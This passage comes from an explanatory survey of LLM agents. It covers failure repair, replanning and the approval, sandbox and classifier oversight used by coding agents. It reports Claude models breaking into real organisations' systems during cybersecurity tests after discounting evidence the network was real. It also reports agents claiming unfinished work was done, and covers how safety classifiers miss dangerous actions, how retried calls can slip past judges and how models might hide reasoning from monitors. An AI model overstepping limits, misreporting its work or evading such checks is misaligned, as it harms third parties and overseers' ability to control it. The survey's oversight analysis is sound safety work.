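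An agent can also have the right goal and a good plan but have a step fail. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models to recover from failed tool calls. They inserted failures into records of tool use and had GPT-5 write the recoveries, producing more than 50,000 examples. They also listed more than 55 typical failures, each with a recommended response. For instance, after a server error the agent should retry at increasingly long intervals, but if the server rejects its credentials and it has no valid ones, it should stop and report the problem. When a call fails, PALADIN finds the most similar failure on the list and carries out the recommended response.

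The table shows the percentage of failures from which each model recovered.

| Model | Without PALADIN | Training only | Training and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Looking up the failure raised scores by 15 to 31 points over training alone. However, GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores partly measure how closely the models follow GPT-5's criteria for a good recovery.

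An agent may also need to know more than the type of error to recover safely. PALADIN's list recommends retrying after a timeout. That is usually harmless for a search, but a refund that timed out may have gone through, and a second request could pay the customer twice. Whether a retry is safe depends on what the action does and, for a refund, whether the payment system recognises a repeated request.

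Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GraSP*, tie the repair more closely to the plan. The links in GraSP's graph of skills record which steps depend on which, and the kind of failure determines which repairs the system tries:

- If a precondition does not hold, it inserts a step to make it true.
- If a step has the wrong input, it replaces the input.
- If a step runs without achieving its purpose, it substitutes another skill or changes the links between steps.
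- If later steps already have what they need, it skips the failed step.

A repair can change only a small region around the failure, and the system keeps the finished steps that the failure did not affect.

With DeepSeek V3.2, the full GraSP system succeeded in 80.6% of ALFWorld's household tasks. Success fell to 78.6% without local repair and to 77.4% when the system replanned everything after a failure. The order was the same in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, with scores of 84.9, 82.9 and 81.8. Xia and colleagues explain that replanning threw away finished work, which the agent then repeated. But replanning scored only about one point lower than no repair, and the full system's score varied by about that much between runs, so the evidence that replanning does harm is weak. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) adds that the comparison between local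 repair and replanning allowed equal numbers of attempts, not equal costs, and that a language model makes some of GraSP's checks.

The graph seems to matter more than the repairs. In 387 cases from a working product, GraSP failed 13.1% of the time, compared with 26.1% for an agent that had the same skills in a plain list. Most of the improvement came from running fewer steps in the wrong order and leaving fewer intermediate results unchecked.

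Local repair should work best when few steps depend on the one that failed. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, calculates how many steps an agent must recheck, on average, after one randomly chosen step breaks:

1 + *R*/*n*

Here *n* is the number of steps, and *R* is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or indirectly. If ten steps are independent, the agent rechecks only the broken one. If each step depends on the one before, *R* is 45 and the agent rechecks 5.5 steps on average. In Tewari's model, the agent should repair shallow damage and replan after deep damage, or give up if even a new plan would not be worthwhile.

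The model also includes a penalty for changing a plan that other people rely on. As replanning gets easier, this penalty becomes the only reason to keep an old plan. A manager who has approved "cancel B" has a reason to want that plan repaired rather than replaced, even if a new one would be slightly better. Tewari checked these results numerically but did not test them on LLM agents.

### How these repairs compare with a Soar impasse

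Soar also classifies a problem before trying to resolve it. The table compares the four main parts of Soar's impasse mechanism with PALADIN and GraSP.

| Part | Soar | PALADIN | GraSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed cause | One of five impasses, identified by a fixed procedure | The most similar of more than 55 known failures | A failed precondition, execution or postcondition, or a timeout |
| Protected substate | A workspace that cannot send commands to the outside world | None: the response is the agent's next action | Partial: a repair must produce a valid graph before it runs |
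| Returned result | A fact or preference; Soar deletes the rest of the substate | The outcome of the response, added to the conversation | A revised graph that keeps unaffected finished steps |
| Reusable rule | A chunk, if chunking is on | None from the current run: training and the list supply the responses | No new repair rule: a memory of successful runs helps choose skills |

GraSP is closer to Soar, but it checks that a graph is valid, which is a much weaker test than simulating what the graph will do. Suppose "cancel B" fails because B has just settled. GraSP could substitute "refund B", which is a good repair unless the plan has already refunded A. A Soar agent could simulate the refund in its substate and find that the customer would pay nothing. GraSP would detect this problem only if someone had included the customer's total among the conditions it checks.

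Without a reusable rule, the agent has to work out the same repair again for the next customer. This is slower, but it keeps a bad repair from being stored and reused, which is a risk with Soar's chunks. Neither set of ablations tests a protected workspace or a learned repair rule. The ablations support classifying failures and, more weakly, limiting repairs, but they don't show whether an LLM agent would benefit from the rest of the impasse mechanism.

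### How often an agent should reconsider

Some mistakes never trigger a repair, such as refunding A after B has lapsed. GraSP would stop that refund only if the refund's preconditions required B to still be pending. Otherwise, to catch the mistake, the agent has to reconsider a plan that appears to be working.

Researchers have varied how often LLM agents replan, with mixed results. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B make a new plan at fixed intervals in a survival game and a graph search. It did better at an intermediate frequency than when it planned before every action or never planned. In *PilotRL* (2025), by contrast, updating the plan every five steps instead of every step lowered success by about 15%. That system normally updates its plan at every step, so the rarer updates may have put it at a disadvantage. On data tasks, *Do Agents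 Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that an agent that wrote a full plan and replanned only when necessary could be as accurate as one that planned each step, while using fewer tokens.

Longer commitment also has a drawback when the agent must guess what it cannot see. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that planned all the way to the goal by guessing the layout of unseen rooms with agents that planned only from what they had observed. The two approaches had similar success rates. In a navigation game, the guessing agents needed about 40% fewer model calls if they had reliable statistics about the layout, but they made more failed attempts. Agents that wrote their guesses into a formal description of the rooms treated these statistics almost as facts. A support agent that treated "most duplicates are still pending"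 almost as a fact would skip a lookup, but it would sometimes try to cancel a charge that had already settled.

When an agent replans may matter more than how often. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested an agent that replanned when its partner's behaviour contradicted its beliefs about that partner. In one setting, it replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. Replanning every ten steps led to 43 replans and a reward of 1,490, while letting a language model decide when to replan led to 119 and 1,480. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) uses a comparable rule in code, which discards a plan once the time elapsed, the agent's position, the objects and the hazards have changed too much since the agent made it. Both rules resemble the "reconsider" function in BDI agents, which takes little compute.

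*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment on how fast the world changes. Its three games continue while the model thinks, advancing one step for every 32,000 tokens at the slowest speed and every 4,000 at the fastest. An agent that thought at length and then followed its plan scored 0.92 at the slowest speed and 0.05 at the fastest. An agent that made a quick decision at every step scored about the same at all speeds, but did badly when the games became harder. An agent that ran both kinds of thinking at once scored 0.90 at the slowest speed and 0.58 at the fastest. However, the quick and slow agents used different models and amounts of reasoning, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reconsidering more often.

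No published experiment appears to vary both how often an LLM agent reconsiders and how fast its world changes, as the Tileworld studies did for BDI agents. Such an experiment could use games like these, with the same model and plan format for every agent. Some agents would reconsider after every step, every four steps or every sixteen, and others only when the plan ended or when a coded rule detected a relevant change. Each agent would play at several rates of change, once with the game paused while the model thinks and once with it running. Pausing the game would separate the effects of changing plans from those of losing time to thinking. Another agent would reconsider as many times as the coded rule triggered reconsideration, but at random moments, to test whether timing matters apart from frequency.

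The results would be more useful if the experiment used a simulated shop where charges settle or lapse and customers change their minds at different rates. The researchers would count wrong refunds as well as solved cases and tokens. Paglieri and colleagues found that planning before every action hurt performance even though their games did not advance while the agent planned, so frequent reconsideration may help LLM agents less than it helped cautious agents in fast-changing versions of Tileworld.

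## What LLM agents in use show about approval, limits and records

Most of the experiments so far ran on benchmarks, where a wrong refund loses no real money. Coding agents already work on real projects, and their developers publish documentation on how the agents separate proposal, judgment and execution, and some data on how people use them. Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can edit files and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can do nearly anything the user could do.

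### Who proposes, who judges and who has authority

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several permission modes for Claude Code. In plan mode, the model explores the project and writes a plan, and the scaffold blocks edits until the user approves it. In manual mode, the scaffold asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, takes the user's place in reviewing the riskier actions.

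Codex relies more on limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system confines the agent to a sandbox, where it can normally write only to the current project and has no network access. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. To do anything outside it, the agent must ask the user or, if the user has turned on Auto-review, a separate reviewer model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who judges the request but not the sandbox.

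| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who judges | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan mode | The model, with a whole plan | The user | The user, because the scaffold blocks edits until they approve |
| Manual requests | The model, one action at a time | The user | The user, for most actions other than reading |
| Automatic approval | The model, one action at a time | Coded rules, then a second model | The rules and the second model |
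| Sandbox | The model | Nobody judges single actions; people set the limits in advance | The agent inside the limits, while the operating system blocks the rest |

A company can also take some authority away from the user. When OpenAI runs Codex internally, administrators decide which sandbox settings are available and which network destinations the agent can reach.

Approving a plan in Claude Code ends plan mode and unblocks editing in general, not just the edits in the plan. Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from their own plans, so a user who approves a plan and chooses auto mode relies on the classifier to catch any harmful departure.

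Some of these separations do not always hold. If the user starts a session with the option to bypass permissions, the scaffold no longer enforces plan mode's block on edits. The model is still instructed not to edit, but any edit it attempts will run. If a user writes "don't push" (don't send code to a shared repository), the classifier treats this as a reason to block a push. But it looks for the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and the scaffold may have removed that message to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a coded "deny rule" to anyone who wants a guarantee.

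Claude Code and Codex both prevent an agent from getting a blocked call through by trying repeatedly. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. JevAct, by contrast, runs a call's second revision without checking it, so an agent can get a call through by continuing to revise it.

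### What the second model can see

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI uses a separate model call to judge actions because the main agent, whose job is to finish the task, may treat a request for approval as another obstacle. In the paper's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three.

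The two companies give their judges different evidence. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but the scaffold removes the agent's explanations and the tools' outputs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the explanations are removed because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the outputs because they might contain an attacker's instructions. Codex's reviewer reads tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and it can look things up itself.

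Each choice of what to show the judge has a drawback. Suppose a support agent proposes to cancel charge B. A judge like Claude Code's would receive the call but not the payment record, so it could not determine whether B was still pending. Anthropic fills one such gap with ordinary code in the scaffold, which checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it and passes the result to the classifier. A judge like Codex's could read the payment record, but it could also read anything an attacker had put there.

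Both judges miss some dangerous actions. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of invented cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. In Anthropic's test, its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions of this kind. With so few cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter flags actions, and the model then reasons at length only about those. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite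 the project's shared history. Similarly, a customer who writes "please sort out my order" has not asked for a refund, and nothing in the payment record would show what they meant.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI's reviewer approved 99% of the requests it received. A perfect judge would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were safe, so the high rate among users does not prove that they are careless. Measuring a judge's false acceptance rate requires showing it proposals that are known to be wrong.

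Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

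Adding the testers' judgment to the classifier's would have helped very little. The classifier let 116 of the commands through, and the testers caught six of those. Blocking every command that either rejected would have stopped 89.6% of the commands instead of 89.0%.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a careful engineer protecting a live database might do much better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

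An independent survey also suggests that people pay limited attention to permission requests. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading secret files and running destructive commands. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review, and the figure was almost the same (61%) among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. Developers who inspected the exact code changes approved four of the riskier types without close review less often, perhaps because the changes gave them something concrete to check. The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

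Many users also turn off some approval requests. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without an approval request. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which amounts to allowing almost anything. OpenAI found the same habit among a sizable minority of its own staff.

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, but only 3% of individual requests. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted than a single command, which may mean little on its own. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimated from about 400,000 sessions that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. The 39% rejection rate does not show that people catch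 more dangerous steps in plans than in requests, because users may reject a plan when they have changed their mind or want more detail, and Anthropic did not report a test with deliberately bad plans.

People often judge an agent's actions after they happen. In real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted Claude Code in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but objected to its work after about 46% of prompts. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of steps. Experienced users apparently stop judging each action and step in when something looks wrong. This is reasonable for code edits, since programmers can usually restore an earlier version, but it would be a poor way to supervise refunds,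 because the money may be gone before anyone objects.

### What usage data cannot show without a control group

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the test with planted commands, where both judges evaluated the same proposals.

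Suppose six of 1,000 manual sessions and six of 1,000 auto-mode sessions involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag all the harmful sessions, but flag 95 manual sessions in total and 250 in auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions will be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though harm was equally common in both. Users also chose their own mode, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Self-selection also affects Anthropic's finding that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more sets of code changes, since busy programmers may be more likely to turn it on. To isolate the effect of the mode, Anthropic would have to assign sessions to the two modes at random and count the harm in every session.

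Wu and colleagues found that among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Such comparisons can be misleading, because heavy users probably hear of more problems and also approve more requests. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but they still do not treat it as cause and effect.

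### Why teams of agents fail

Records of failed runs can show where a design breaks down. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied teams of LLM agents in which, for example, one agent plans, another writes code and a third tests it. Human experts first analysed 150 traces and sorted the failures into 14 types. The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then helped sort the failures in more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks into the same types.

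The failure types fall into three groups. A little over 40% of the failures came from how the system was specified and designed, for example when agents ignored a requirement, repeated finished steps or did not recognise when to stop. About a third came from poor coordination, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. The rest, a little over a fifth, were checking failures, in which the team stopped too early, checked too little or reached the wrong verdict.

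A better judge could prevent more or fewer than a fifth of the failures. A good final check could also catch an ignored requirement, which counts as a design failure, but a team might find an error and still be unable to fix it. Designers can use the counts to decide where to look, but they would need to add the judge in an experiment to measure how much it helps.

*MAESTRO* (2026) found that different language models fail in characteristically different ways, so the shares from 2025 may not apply to a team built on current models. It also found that runs that go wrong often finish without an error message. Developers see this with single agents too, and 41% of those in Wu and colleagues' survey often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

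*MAESTRO* also gives reason for caution about automatic coding of failures, because several language models that judged the same failures disagreed about the causes. The models saw only the team's final response and the correct answer, so missing information may explain some of the disagreement. A judge with the full trace could at least see what each agent received.

### A false belief and a missing limit

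In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their cybersecurity skills. The task was to find secret information hidden on another machine in a fictional network. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and Claude had no internet access. In fact, it did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that the tests could measure their abilities.

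By September there were four such incidents, which Anthropic examined in detail in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models saw evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment.

The model relied on the same false belief, that the network was a simulation, both to propose actions and to judge them. In a simulation, breaking into the next machine would be a harmless and sensible step towards the goal, so the model had no separate reason to stop. A second model with the same prompt could easily have approved the same actions. In the shop, a support agent that wrongly believed it was using a test copy of the payment system might refund every order as an exercise, and a judge with the same instructions might approve the refunds.

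Soar's single working memory has the same weakness. A working limit on network access would have held regardless of what the model believed. But people had misunderstood how the test environment was set up, so the limit was missing and the prompt was false. A limit is an independent safeguard only if someone checks that it exists. For network access, the check can be simple. Before the run, a program inside the environment tries to reach an outside address, and the test starts only if the attempt fails. OpenAI's documentation includes commands that let users test Codex's sandbox in a similar way.

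Because Anthropic had stored the transcripts, it could search them for further cases afterwards. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude to review more closely. The process found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. It could have missed incidents that showed none of those signs or that Claude misjudged.

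### Written reasoning and logged actions

A transcript can contain both what an agent did and the reasons it gave, but the stated reasons are less reliable evidence. The rules in a Soar trace caused the agent's choice. A language model's written reasoning can influence what it does next, but it leaves out much of the model's computation. The model can make a decision for one reason and write another, or omit the step that mattered. One of the 14 failure types in Cemri and colleagues' study is an agent acting against its stated reasoning.

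Better models may make this record less complete. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. If an agent writes that it intends to hide a mistake, an overseer has good grounds to investigate, even if each action looks harmless. Anthropic therefore treats monitoring an agent's reasoning as a complement to a judge that looks only at actions. Trębacz and colleagues also recommend such monitoring, because a model hiding its intentions could submit an innocent-looking request. But innocent reasoning is weak evidence that an action is safe. Anthropic's classifier did worse on the test of actions that went beyond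 the user's wishes when it could read the agent's messages and the tools' outputs.

Records that the scaffold makes as events happen are more dependable because they do not rely on the model's account of itself. The scaffold records the action the model proposed, the verdict and who gave it, the call that ran, and its output. In the duplicate-charge case, these records would show that the agent proposed refunding A, that an employee approved, and that the payment system accepted the refund a second later.

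For this to work, the agent must not be able to change the log. Claude Code's classifier blocks attempts to write to the session's transcript, but it can make mistakes, so it is safer to store the log where the agent has no permission to write. Someone also has to keep the log and read it. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Even a complete log may contain little about why a judge decided as it did. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier outputs yes or no without reasons, and in most sessions the agent receives only a fixed message when the classifier blocks something. An entry that reads "approved by user" shows only that someone pressed a button, which many of Anthropic's testers also did for a dangerous command. The record of an action can also lack detail. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the call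 may contain only the program's name, so the scaffold has to save the program as it was when it ran for anyone to find out later what it did.
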